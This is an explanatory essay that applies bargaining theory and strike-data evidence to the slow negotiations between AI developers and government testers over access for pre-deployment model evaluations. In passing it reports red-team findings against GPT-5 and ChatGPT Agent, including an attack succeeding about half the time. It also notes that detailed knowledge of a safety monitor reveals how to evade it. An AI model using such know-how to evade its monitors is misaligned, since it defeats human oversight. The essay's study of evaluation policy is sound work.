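# Why AI developers and regulators take so long to agree on access for model evaluations

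## What is being bargained over, and why is delay a puzzle?

Model evaluations test what an AI system can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. AI developers test their own models. Governments also want to test the most capable ones, often before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. They usually need the developer's cooperation because the model is on the developer's computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests by voluntary arrangement. The American testing centre CAISI, which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, works through agreements with the companies. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, can back its requests with legal powers. All three still have to agree with developers on evaluation access, which covers the model, its variants, its documentation and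 the time to test.

Talks about access can last for months, although both sides say they want the testing. Economists have used bargaining theory for decades to study such delays, mostly in wage talks, lawsuits and wars. Their results are theorems about idealised players, so we need separate evidence that they also describe AI developers and regulators.

### What an access deal settles

The version of the model probably matters most, since it limits what every test can find. Testers can use the public interface with all the safeguards running, which burdens the developer very little but also teaches the testers little. When the model declines to help with a cyberattack, they can't know whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the answer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) therefore asked for a "helpful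 only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model decline harmful requests, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on tasks the testers choose. This access lets testers estimate what a skilled attacker might eventually get out of the model, but it requires the developer to let outsiders handle the most dangerous variant it owns. Developers have reason to worry about this, since the institute itself concedes that evaluation work might produce systems riskier than the ones it started from.

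Testing could also begin earlier, on a stand-in such as an intermediate checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The AI Security Institute considered doing most of its work on such "proxy" models. This would allow more time for testing before release, but how closely a proxy must resemble the final model was still an open question, and a developer may not want an unfinished product judged. The deepest form of access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. That would give testers independence, but the developer's main asset could then leak from premises it doesn't control. The British list of what testers need does not include the weights.

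Developers and regulators also bargain over what testers may see besides the model's answers. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and developers run separate monitors that scan conversations for misuse. Seeing either can help a tester learn why an attack worked. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, summarised what Anthropic and OpenAI reported about such access in October 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, British testers got helpful-only variants and the safety monitor's chain of thought (the monitor's own written reasoning, not that of the model under test). They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. American testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and used them to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. These accounts come from organisations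 that took part and had an incentive to present the work as a success. Still, a repaired flaw is a concrete gain for both sides. Developers worry that anyone who knows in detail how a monitor works also knows a lot about how to evade it.

The number of days needed for testing is hard to fix in advance because it depends on what the tests find. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing as an ideal it was working towards. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work and new attack strategies. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and perhaps for studies of whether people do a harmful task better with the model's help. The models that worry testers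 most therefore take the longest to test. A developer with a launch date wants a fixed window, but testers who agree to one may have to stop just after finding something worrying.

The location of the tests determines which side has to trust the other. If they run on the developer's servers, the developer could log the testers' questions and, in the worst case, train the next model to do well on them. The British testers wanted guarantees against logging to protect the integrity of their evaluations. If the tests run on government machines, the developer has to rely on the government's security. The AI Security Institute said its measures for protecting sensitive material include named access lists, regular penetration tests of its own systems, and code names for each company and each pre-deployment exercise.

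Testers also want to publish their findings, because otherwise nobody outside can use them to check a company's claims. A developer will want to read the findings first and keep commercial details out. Testers, for their part, hoped to tell developers enough to make a finding credible and fixable without revealing their full method. A bad result could lead to a repair, a postponed release, a report to the security services, or nothing. The AI Security Institute wrote that governments and companies still needed a shared standard for which capabilities are dangerous and what a developer must do once a model has them. It also thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. A developer who agrees to testing on those terms doesn't know what will happen if its model fails.

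### Why two reasonable parties should agree at once

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over how to do so. His standard example is a house whose owner would sell for £50,000 or more and whose buyer would pay up to £70,000. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, which is what the two sides together gain from an agreement. A side's disagreement payoff is what it gets while there is no agreement. The owner, for example, goes on living in the house. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience, as the fraction of its value a gain keeps if it comes one period later. A gain of 100 next month is worth 80 today to someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.80, and 95 to someone more patient, with a factor of 0.95.

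The surplus in an access deal includes flaws found before criminals find them, an outside check that customers believe, and officials who know what is coming. To apply the theory, we have to assume that each package of terms gives each side some number of points, and that the points add up to a fixed total. This is a strong simplification, because some terms can't be divided as finely as money. For example, a tester either gets the helpful-only version of the model or does not.

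In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players bargain over how to divide a surplus of size 1. Here the regulator proposes first, with discount factor d1, and the developer responds, with discount factor d2. The regulator names a split. If the developer accepts, the game ends. If the developer rejects, a period passes and the developer names a split, which the regulator accepts or rejects, and so on with no limit on the number of rounds. Players who never agree get nothing. Both know all of this, including how patient the other is. Rubinstein looked for a perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player does the best it can against the other from every point of the game onward. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

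Write x for the share the regulator keeps when the regulator proposes, and y for the share the developer keeps when the developer proposes. Suppose the regulator is about to make an offer. By refusing it, the developer can get y one period later, which is worth d2·y today. So the developer will take d2·y and turn down anything less. The regulator has no reason to offer more than that, which means

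x = 1 − d2·y.

The same argument with the roles reversed gives

y = 1 − d1·x.

Substituting the expression for y into the equation for x gives x = 1 − d2 + d1·d2·x, and hence

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

The developer gets the rest. This derivation assumes that a player makes the same offer whenever its turn comes. Rubinstein proved the stronger result that no other division can occur in a perfect equilibrium. *Sequential Bargaining in a Stochastic Environment* (Breccia, 2006) sets out a version with unequal discount factors, in which the players also reach agreement in the first round.

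In this example, which uses invented numbers, the surplus is 100 and the monthly discount factor is 0.80 for the regulator and 0.95 for the developer. The regulator proposes first and gets 0.05 / 0.24 of the surplus, or about 21, leaving the developer about 79. The developer gains nothing by refusing, because it would propose next month and keep about 83, which is worth 0.95 × 83, or about 79, today. The regulator gains nothing by offering less than 79, because the developer would refuse and make a proposal a month later that left the regulator about 17.

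If the two swap discount factors, making the regulator the more patient side, the regulator gets 83 and the developer 17. If both have 0.95, they split the surplus almost evenly, 51 to 49. In every case they sign on the first day, so patience affects the terms but not the date. The terms also depend on the kind of loss that waiting causes. Rubinstein found a far more lopsided division when each side loses a fixed amount per period instead of a fraction of the gain. A proposer who loses less per period than the other side takes everything, and a proposer who loses more gets only the amount the other side loses in one period.

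Suppose the regulator and the developer sign the 21-to-79 deal six months late. Valued as of the first day, the regulator's 21 has shrunk to about 5 and the developer's 79 to about 58, so more than a third of the surplus is gone. Both would have been better off signing the same deal at the start, and the puzzle is why they didn't.

One explanation for delay is that negotiators make mistakes. Cramton and Tracy (1992) recount in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* that John Hicks concluded in 1932 that most strikes come from faulty negotiation. Their data make this hard to accept as a general explanation. Of 5,002 American wage negotiations between 1970 and 1989, all in bargaining units of at least 1,000 workers, 57 percent involved a strike, a lockout or a period of work under an expired contract, and experienced negotiators are unlikely to bungle more than half their cases. Rubinstein's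 result is therefore most useful as a baseline. When real parties take months, either something besides bargaining is delaying them or one of the assumptions behind the result is false.

### Refusal, lag, efficient waiting and wasteful delay

A regulator may lack access for any of four quite different reasons, which look the same from outside. Bargaining theorists set out to explain only one of them.

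The parties may have no surplus to divide. In Muthoo's example, the housing market picks up, so that a house is worth £80,000 to its owner and £75,000 to the buyer, and no price suits both. A developer could be in this position over access to its model's weights if it thinks the damage from a leak outweighs anything the tests could bring to either side. It is then refusing access, even if it says that talks are continuing. More time, a deadline or a better mediator won't help. A different package, such as tests on the developer's own premises, might help if it lowers the risk by more than it lowers the value of the results.

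Practical lag is the time the work would take even if the parties agreed on everything. Somebody has to vet staff, secure a test room, set up accounts and connect the test software to the model. The AI Security Institute tried to do as much of this as possible in advance, by designing its tests and drafting its reports before it received a model. One can estimate this lag from the tasks involved, and it should shrink with practice. If a second deal between the same two parties takes as long as the first, practical lag becomes a less convincing explanation for the delay.

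Waiting can also be efficient, because the surplus may grow. In *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information* (Merlo and Wilson, 1995), the size of the surplus and the order of moves change at random from one period to the next. The follow-up, *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* (Merlo and Wilson, 1997), proves that players with a common discount factor reach an efficient outcome, and gives the conditions under which they delay agreement to get there. *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (Ortner, 2012) restates the result by comparing the bargainers to a single owner of the whole surplus who chooses when to take it. Two bargainers with the same beliefs settle exactly when that owner would stop waiting.

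A two-state example of Ortner's shows how the calculation goes. The surplus is low today, at some value l below 1. Each period there is a chance q that it jumps to 1 for good. With a common discount factor d, settling today is efficient only if

l ≥ d·q / (1 − d·(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is what the future jump is worth today. For an access deal, suppose that testing an early checkpoint would bring 60 percent of what testing the nearly final model would bring, and that d is 0.90. If the nearly final model has an even chance of being ready in any given month, the right-hand side is 0.82. Both sides should then wait, and neither has cause for complaint. If the chance is only one in ten, the right-hand side drops to 0.47 and they should sign now and test the checkpoint. (These values are again illustrations. Nobody negotiating access writes down an l or a q, although a release schedule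 would give a fair idea of both.)

This innocent explanation applies best before release, because most of what pre-deployment testing offered is gone once the public has the model. Later tests are still useful, and the AI Security Institute runs them to monitor models in ordinary use and to set baselines for new ones. The proof of efficiency also assumes a common discount factor, which a regulator and a developer are unlikely to have. Ortner notes a related model, by Cripps, in which inefficiency can arise only because buyer and seller discount differently. Breccia, who built on Cripps's work, found that a firm and a union making alternating offers hold out for a larger surplus, and so invest later, than they would under a cooperative solution. A delay that begins for a good reason can therefore last too long. Finally, "efficient" here means efficient for the two parties. A delay that suits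 both the agency and the company may still be bad for the people a dangerous model would harm, who take no part in the bargaining.

The remaining kind of delay is wasteful, because the parties could have signed earlier on terms that both would have preferred to the later deal. The six-month case of the regulator and the developer above is an example. The best evidence of wasteful delay would be a final agreement whose terms one side had offered months before, for the same model, when no preparatory work was outstanding. Such evidence is rarely public, since the parties seldom release their drafts. Real negotiations will usually combine wasteful delay with other kinds. Four months of talks might include three weeks of security checks, a month of sensible waiting for a better version, and about ten weeks of wasteful delay.

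### Selling the model while the talks go on

The invented discount factor is lower for the regulator (0.80) than for the developer (0.95) because a regulator that wants to test before release loses much of its gain with each month of delay. A developer often loses little, because in many cases it is allowed to sell the model during negotiations.

Muthoo distinguishes two kinds of option for an owner selling a house. An outside option, such as a fixed offer from another buyer, ends the talks for good if the owner takes it, while an inside option is the benefit of living in the house during the talks. In *Inside Options*, Muthoo (2009) gives the seller a steady flow of benefit for as long as she keeps the object. Sales revenue during access talks is an inside option of this kind. Suppose a developer earns 50 a month from a model, and an access deal would add 4 a month by catching flaws early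 and improving its reputation. A month of delay costs the developer 4 if it can sell the model during the talks, but 54 if it has to keep the model off the market until the tests are over.

Wage talks provide much evidence on disputes in which business carries on. American workers whose contract has run out may keep working under the old terms while the union negotiates, which Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. In the negotiations they studied, holdouts were much more common than strikes and lasted longer on average. Holdouts occurred in 47 percent of negotiations, strikes in 10 percent and lockouts in 0.4 percent. The median holdout lasted 32 days and the mean was 63, compared with 27 and 43 for strikes. The parallel with AI is loose, however, because in a holdout the workers still receive their wages and the employer still gets its output under the old contract. A regulator seeking access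 to a new model has no old contract to fall back on, and the testers may get nothing while the developer collects its revenue.

In Rubinstein's model, reducing the developer's losses from delay gives the regulator worse terms but does not postpone agreement. With the regulator's discount factor held at 0.80, raising the developer's from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the regulator's share from 21 to about 5 out of 100. If release has to wait for the tests and this lowers the developer's discount factor to 0.70, the regulator's share rises to 68. A share of 5 is still an agreement, but it may give the agency only a few days on the public interface. If its officials cannot accept so little, for political reasons or because the tests would be worthless, the talks stall. When both sides lose little by waiting, they are also under less pressure to end a stall that has some other cause. Muthoo describes the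 extreme case, in which neither side loses anything by haggling and so neither ever has a reason to give way.

Income during the talks can also make delay possible when each side's income depends on what the other does in the meantime. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, kept Rubinstein's alternating offers and added a game that the parties play after every rejected offer. In one of their examples, this game is a prisoners' dilemma. Each side gets 0.4 if both are accommodating and nothing if both are hostile. If only one is hostile, it gets 0.6 and the other loses 0.2. An agreement would be worth 1 per period to the two together. Immediate agreement on Rubinstein's terms is still an equilibrium, but not the only one, because each side can now reward or punish the other between offers. Both sides may therefore stick to a later agreement because each expects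 a worse deal if it deviates. Even fully rational parties who know everything about each other can delay in this way, provided they are patient enough.

The result has limits. If the interim payoffs are fixed, whatever their values, the parties still agree immediately. In a second example, where a party that is hostile to an accommodating partner gains 0.9 and the partner loses 1.1, Busch and Wen find that immediate agreement is again the only equilibrium, because accommodating the other side means a loss too large for anyone to compensate. Whether access talks resemble the first example is conjecture, but the parties can certainly help or hurt each other while they negotiate. A developer can brief officials informally or stop returning calls, and a government can praise a product, warn against it or decline to buy it.

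### The assumptions behind immediate agreement

The other explanations for delay between rational players also relax an assumption of Rubinstein's that real parties may violate. Muthoo names two main causes of costly delay: missing information and tactics by which negotiators limit their own options. Ortner's longer list adds news that arrives during the talks and reputations for stubbornness.

Rubinstein's players know the size of the surplus and each other's patience. A developer, however, may have private information, something one side knows and the other does not, such as the results of its own tests. Rubinstein's players also hold the same beliefs about what will happen if they wait. If the two sides are instead optimistic, which in bargaining theory means that the shares they expect add up to more than there is to share, there may be no offer that satisfies both. Rubinstein's game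 ends when a player accepts an offer, and each player then receives the agreed share. An access agreement runs for weeks or years after it is signed, and either side may later gain by breaking it. If nothing stops them from doing so, the parties have a commitment problem.

A player in the model also accepts any offer worth at least as much as waiting, and accepting does the player no harm later. A company that expects to face a dozen other governments might lose a lot by looking soft towards the first. If the agency has similar worries, the talks can turn into a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give in and waiting hurts both. Finally, every month in Rubinstein's model is alike, whereas real talks have launch dates, summits and legal deadlines. A negotiator who expects the other side to concede only in the last week has little reason to concede earlier.

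## How does private information slow agreement?

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the two sides agree on the first day because each can work out the least the other will accept. A developer and a regulator can't work this out because each lacks facts the other has.

The developer has seen its own test results. It knows when it plans to release the model, and therefore how much a month of outside testing would hurt. It also knows how much of its engineers' time access would take and how great the risk of a leak would be. The regulator knows how good its testers are, and so how much they are likely to find. It also has a better idea than the developer of what it would do with a bad finding. Both sides have reason to misrepresent what they know. A developer that exaggerates the burden of access may get better terms, and a regulator that understates how much it wants access may have to concede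 less.

This picture of access talks is a plausible assumption, not a documented fact. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) make a similar assumption in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, where only the developer knows what deploying its model is worth. In their example, Google might have internal data showing that its newest Gemini model will bring in $3 billion. But their analysis assumes that the law requires every developer to submit its system for testing, so nobody bargains over access. The rest of this section applies general bargaining theory to a case it was not written for. It also leaves out cases where the two sides draw different conclusions from the same evidence, which can delay agreement even when neither hides anything.

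### Making a low offer first

Suppose that access to a model is worth 6 to the regulator. Giving it costs the developer either 1 or 4. The developer knows which, while the regulator only knows that the chance of a cost of 1 is 60 percent. The regulator pays with concessions, such as a shorter test window or a say over what it publishes, and a concession worth x to the developer costs the regulator x. The regulator can make one offer now and another in a month, and both sides have a monthly discount factor of 0.5. (All the numbers are invented.)

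An offer of 4 would satisfy either kind of developer at once and leave the regulator with 2. Screening, which means making a low offer first and seeing who takes it, brings more. To see why, start from the second month. If the developer has refused the first offer and the regulator concludes that its cost must be 4, the regulator will offer 4. A low-cost developer that waited for this would gain 3, which is worth 1.5 today. It will therefore accept 2.5 now, which also leaves it with 1.5. A high-cost developer refuses 2.5, because accepting would mean a loss. The regulator's expected payoff is

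0.6 × (6 − 2.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.5.

So the regulator screens, and the high-cost developer waits a month for terms that the regulator could have offered on the first day. By then the deal is worth half as much to the regulator, and the developer is no better off. Averaged over both kinds of developer, the delay destroys 0.4 in value. The regulator is still 0.5 better off because it pays the low-cost developer less.

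Waiting makes the developer's refusal believable. Any developer can claim that access would cost it 4, but if the regulator offers slightly more than 2.5, only a developer whose cost really is 4 would rather wait.

The regulator would do better still with a single final offer of 1. Low-cost developers would accept, giving it an average of 0.6 × 5 = 3. But after a refusal, the regulator knows that an offer of 4 would bring it 2 and walking away would bring it nothing, so its threat to walk away is hard to believe.

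### Why this delay should almost vanish

Write d for the discount factor between one offer and the next. The low-cost developer now accepts 1 + 3d, and the regulator's payoff from screening becomes

0.6 × (5 − 3d) + 0.4 × d × 2 = 3 − d.

Offering 4 immediately still yields 2, so the gain from screening is 1 − d. As rounds get shorter, d approaches 1 and the gain approaches zero. In the table, the discount factor stays at 0.5 per 30 days and only the time between offers changes.

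| Time between offers | d | First offer | Regulator's payoff | Gain from screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 days | 0.85 | 3.55 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 day | 0.98 | 3.93 | 2.02 | 0.02 |

If a low-cost developer has to wait only a day for an offer of 4, it won't accept much less today. The high-cost developer's wait also shrinks, from a month to a day. These figures assume that the regulator can keep making offers after the second one. Readers can check, using the general solution in the survey *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* by Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), that the regulator never needs a third offer, however short the rounds. If the second offer had to be the last, short rounds would favour a tougher opening offer, because a fixed end to the talks makes the threat to walk away credible.

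Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that the only seller of a durable product would lose its monopoly power if it could change its price often, because customers would wait for the next cut. Economists call this the Coase conjecture. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved a bargaining version in 1986. In their game, the uninformed side makes all the offers, and everyone knows that a deal would bring at least some fixed positive gain. As the rounds get shorter, the opening offer approaches what the toughest type would accept, and the time to settlement approaches zero. In the access example, the regulator offers almost 4 on the first day.

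A seller who cannot commit to a price loses much of their bargaining power, even when offers are a week apart. In a standard example that Ausubel and colleagues work through, the seller's cost is zero and the buyer's valuation may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who could commit to one price would ask 0.5. Without that commitment, and with an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the opening price falls to 0.042 with weekly offers and to about 0.016 with daily offers.

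Long negotiations are therefore hard to explain by private information alone. Ausubel and colleagues point out that this kind of bargaining model produces real delay only if something stops the parties from making offers quickly, or if one side is much more patient than the other. An agency that needs lawyers and ministers to approve each new concession does make offers slowly, and in the model this slowness improves its terms. But if the parties need only two offers to agree, a three-week approval process between them explains three weeks of delay, not six months.

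Changing who makes the offers has less predictable effects. If the developer made all of them, it would ask for nearly the whole 6 on the first day and the regulator would accept, since the regulator has no private information for the developer to uncover. But when the two sides alternate, in the version that Ausubel and colleagues analyse, agreement usually takes more offers than when only the uninformed side proposes.

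The conjecture also needs the guaranteed gain. If a deal might be worth next to nothing, slow concessions can be an equilibrium. The regulator follows a schedule of gradually improving offers, and the developer believes the schedule because it expects the regulator to give way quickly after any departure from it. The regulator keeps to the schedule because it would otherwise lose its reputation for slowness. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that equilibria of this kind allow long delays even when offers follow each other very quickly.

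### Waiting as a signal

During the 1984 talks between General Motors Canada and the United Auto Workers, the subject of the documentary *Final Offer*, a union leader said a month's strike might convince him that the company had nothing more to give, but five days wouldn't. In 1987, Admati and Perry modeled this idea as a game in which a player who rejects an offer chooses how long to wait before replying, and nobody can make an offer in the meantime. Delay hurts a low-cost developer more than a high-cost one because the low-cost developer has more to gain from a deal. A long enough silence therefore proves that a developer's costs are high.

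The access example shows how long the silence must last. Because both sides can now make offers, they split a surplus known to both about evenly if they are equally patient and can make offers in quick succession. A low-cost developer and the regulator share a surplus of 5, so the developer would receive a concession of 3.5 and gain 2.5. A high-cost developer and the regulator share a surplus of 2, so the developer would receive 5 and gain 1. Suppose the regulator opens with 3.5. If a low-cost developer could pass as a high-cost one without waiting, it would get 5 instead and gain 4. To remove the temptation, the wait must reduce the value of that gain from 4 to 2.5. With a discount factor of 0.5 a month, this takes about 20 days. The high-cost developer therefore stays silent for about 20 days and then asks for 5, which the regulator accepts.

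The delay from screening shrinks when the parties can make offers faster, but this one does not, because its length depends on what the developer has to prove. This outcome requires the regulator to think initially that low costs are fairly likely. Otherwise the regulator would offer 5.

The weak point is that the parties must stay silent. Once the developer has declined to answer, the regulator knows that the developer's costs are high, and both would gain by settling for 5 immediately, but the rule against talking prevents this. Ausubel and colleagues observe that the silence would no longer work as a signal if the parties could resume talking any earlier. With ordinary alternating offers and some restrictions on strategies, the informed side makes no serious offer, because a serious offer would show that it has much to gain and the other side would exploit this. The talks then resemble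 the one-sided game, in which delay almost vanishes.

Cramton and Tracy, whose model of wage talks builds on Admati and Perry's, concede the problem but argue that ordinary rounds of offers can produce nearly the same outcome when strategies can depend on the whole history of the talks. It is doubtful that a developer can make itself unreachable. It might tell an agency that nobody can discuss terms until after a launch, but the agency could still email a better offer.

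### When a model's hazards matter to both sides

The developer's private information discussed so far affects only its own costs, but its test results matter to both sides. If they show that the model is hazardous, the developer probably has more to lose from letting outsiders test it, while the regulator has more to gain because there is more to find. Similarly, what a used-car dealer knows about a car bears on its worth to both the dealer and the customer.

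In this version of the example, access to a harmless model costs its developer 1 and is worth 2 to the regulator, while access to a hazardous model costs 4 and is worth 6. As before, 60 percent of developers have the lower cost. Both sides know that access is worth more than it costs in either case. But an offer of 4, which any developer would accept, buys access worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 on average, so the regulator would lose by making it. Any offer below 4 attracts only developers of harmless models.

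Evans and Vincent studied this kind of bargaining in papers published in 1989. Deneckere and Liang later solved the case in which the uninformed side makes all the offers, in work circulated in 1999 and published in 2006. With the numbers above and almost no delay between offers, their result implies that the regulator opens with about 1.33 and a third of the harmless developers accept. Half of the remaining models are hazardous, so access to a remaining model is worth 4 on average, and the regulator can offer 4 without expecting a loss.

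The offer of 4 can't come soon after the offer of 1.33, or no developer would have accepted 1.33. A harmless developer gains 0.33 by accepting early and 3 by holding out for 4. The two are equally attractive only if waiting reduces a gain to one ninth of its value. If a gain loses half its value each month, that takes a little over three months.

Making offers faster does not shorten this wait. It persists when the value of access, averaged over all developers, is below the highest cost. If the average were 4 or more, the Coase conjecture would hold again. In *Bargaining With Common Values*, Vincent found that agreements in such models typically have a significant chance of being significantly delayed. He also gave an example in which the parties rationally break off talks although both know that a deal would benefit them. Some of the waiting is unnecessary even given the parties' private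 information, since Ausubel and colleagues show that a different procedure could make more of the deals happen earlier.

Among the private-information models, this one seems to suit access talks best, because what the developer knows about its AI model affects both sides almost by definition. But it assumes that the developer has more to lose from access when its AI model is more hazardous. A company that wants outside help with a dangerous model, and fixes what the testers find, may instead want access more when its own results are worse. It would then accept the offers the regulator most wants to make, and the problem would disappear.

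### A limit on every procedure

In all these examples, a deal is certain to be worth making. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 how much harder agreement becomes when a deal might not be worth making. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, both risk-neutral, who each know only their own valuation. The valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere within its own range. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

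Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

- make honesty each side's best strategy;
- leave neither side worse off, on average, for taking part;
- work without money from outside;
- produce a deal in exactly the cases where one is worthwhile.

The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules, including those with a mediator.

The proof in Ausubel and colleagues starts from a scheme that leads buyers and sellers to report their valuations honestly. When they trade, the buyer pays the seller's valuation and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can improve its price by lying, and each gains the full difference between the valuations. Together they gain twice what the trade creates, so somebody must cover the shortfall. Entry fees could help, but a fee high enough to cover it would drive away the seller with the highest valuation or the buyer with the lowest.

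If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure captures 84 percent of the available gains. It allows a deal only when the gain exceeds one quarter, so the parties must give up smaller gains even after discovering them, which real negotiators would find hard. The theorem also covers delay if both sides discount at the same rate, since a late deal is worth a fraction of an immediate one.

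The theorem does not cover all access talks. It does not apply to the first screening example, where an offer of 4 always works and the regulator holds back only to get better terms. It could apply to talks over a model's weights, where there may be no surplus. It does not apply if the parties' only private information is how patient they are, since they can then agree on terms between their known valuations. Correlated valuations may also allow an efficient deal.

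Dropping one of the four requirements also avoids the problem. An outside funder could pay part of the developer's costs. A law could remove the developer's right to refuse, though it would sometimes force access that costs more than it is worth. Initial ownership also matters. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer proved in 1987 that two partners who each own a large enough share of an asset can divide it efficiently, because neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling. A regulator with a legal right to some access is perhaps a little closer to that position than one with no rights.

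The theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable, but not how the talks would go. Cramton's *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* studies talks in which both sides have private information and neither knows whether a deal is desirable, so they must reveal something before they can agree. A seller with a low valuation reveals it early, while one with a high valuation first makes offers that nobody would accept and reveals its valuation later. A flaw in this account is that a low-valuation seller can be tempted to imitate a high-valuation one. Ausubel and colleagues report that if the two sides' ranges of valuations coincide and offers can follow each other quickly, this temptation is so strong that the chance of any trade falls almost to zero.

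### Does refusal reveal danger?

A regulator might conclude that a company that refuses access to its model must have something to hide, since a company with a safe model would be glad to open it up. Grossman and Milgrom each published a general version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods.

Suppose hazard scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and developers want regulators to believe their score is low. If no developer disclosed its results, a regulator would assume a score of 50, the average. Every developer below 50 would then gain by disclosing. The undisclosed scores would now average 75, so developers below 75 would gain by disclosing too. This would continue until only the developer of the worst model stayed silent, and regulators could infer its score from its silence.

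This reasoning assumes that disclosure doesn't harm the developer, but granting access does. Suppose the harm is equivalent to regulators adding 30 points to the developer's score. A developer with score h then grants access only if h + 30 is less than the score regulators assume for those who refuse. Disclosure stops at h = 40, because the remaining scores, from 40 to 100, average 70, which is exactly 40 + 30. Some of the developers who refuse then have quite safe models. If the harm is equivalent to 50 points, no developer grants access and regulators learn nothing from a refusal.

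The argument also requires that developers know their scores and that regulators know this. If half of all developers have not tested for the hazard, regulators can't distinguish them from developers that stay silent about bad results. In this example, informed developers with scores above about 59 stay silent, and 59 is also the regulator's best guess for the score of any developer that refuses. Most large developers test their own models, but new kinds of attack may produce results they can't predict. A company whose own tests were clean could reasonably worry about what outside testers would find and how officials would use it.

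A regulator can learn different things from a refusal, depending on what the developer is keeping private. In the screening example, a developer that turns down 2.5 shows only that access is burdensome for it, perhaps because its security team is small. In the example with hazardous models, the share of hazardous ones among those still holding out rises from 40 to 50 percent, which justifies somewhat more suspicion but is far from proof. A refusal becomes stronger evidence of a hazardous model as access becomes less burdensome and as regulators learn which tests a developer has already run.

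### The evidence from strikes

Economists have mostly tested these theories on strikes, where the firm knows its profits and the union does not. In *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, Kennan and Wilson (1989) compared three types of model (war of attrition, screening and signalling) with findings from Canada and the United States. Screening and signalling models seem to fit better, because a war of attrition ends with one side taking everything, while wage talks usually end in compromise. Both imply that strikes are more frequent and longer when the union is more uncertain about the firm's profits. They also imply that longer strikes end in lower wages, because the firms that endure them are less profitable.

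The prediction about uncertainty has some support. Tracy tested it on major American contract negotiations from 1973 to 1977 in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*. Tracy's studies of American data measured uncertainty by the volatility of a firm's share price, and found that strikes were more common and lasted longer at firms with greater relative volatility. However, share-price volatility is an indirect measure of what a union doesn't know, and volatile firms may differ from others in many ways. Researchers can seldom observe the private information, even afterwards, so they have a lot of freedom to choose assumptions that fit the data.

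The prediction that longer strikes end in lower wages has done worse. McConnell (1989) found that American wage settlements fell by 3 percent per 100 days of strike, as the theory implies. Card's *Strikes and Wages* (1990) set out a model with the same prediction and tested it on a large sample of agreements, but the working-paper version reports no systematic relation between wages and strike outcomes. Card's *An Empirical Study of Strikes and Wages* used more than 2,000 agreements from Canadian manufacturing and found real wages uncorrelated with both the incidence and the length of strikes. This is a serious failure, since lower wages are supposed to reward a firm for holding out.

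Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, offered a way to reconcile the theory with Card's result. The cost of a strike changes as inventories and strike funds run out. If that cost rises later, wages may fall only slowly at first, or even rise. This explanation is reasonable, but a theory that allows for falling, flat and rising wages is harder to refute.

In the earlier study, Cramton and Tracy got such a model to fit the data fairly well by adjusting one number, the union's uncertainty about the firm. They assumed an interest rate of 10 percent and contracts of 2.7 years. When the firm's valuation of the workforce was equally likely to lie anywhere within 7 percent of its average, the model produced disputes in 52 percent of negotiations, lasting 32 days on average. The actual figures were 57 percent and a median of 37 days. However, they didn't formally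 test the fit, and some details don't match. The model implies that, for any one firm and union, settlement becomes more likely as a dispute goes on. In the data, about 11 percent of open disputes settled each week after the first, with no clear upward trend. To reproduce this, Cramton and Tracy had to assume 26 groups of firms with different levels of uncertainty. The basic model also predicts disputes in at least half of all negotiations, but the actual figure for utilities was 43 percent.

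In their model, making a dispute more costly does not make it shorter. Even if a strike costs 100 times as much as continuing to work under the old contract, the firm takes just as long to prove that its profits are low. Higher costs increase the loss from each day of waiting, but they also increase the wage saving that the firm gets by waiting, and the two effects cancel out. The similar median lengths of strikes and holdouts fit this fairly well, though the means are further apart. If the result carried over to AI, a rule that kept models off the market until testing was complete would, as in Rubinstein's model, improve the regulator's terms without bringing agreement forward. The result assumes that losses during a dispute are proportional to the value of the deal, which may not be true of the losses from a missed launch date.

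Parties may also wait to learn from others' negotiations. Kuhn and Gu argued in 1996 that unions and firms hold out to see what similar firms' talks reveal about conditions in the industry. If so, holdouts should be more common when many pairs negotiate at once, and their lengths should cluster within an industry. Holdouts that end late should also lead to fewer strikes. According to Ausubel and colleagues, data from Canadian manufacturing between 1965 and 1988 supported all three predictions. Several governments now negotiate with the same few AI developers about similar tests. If each is waiting to see what the others obtain, their talks should overlap for a long time and end close together.

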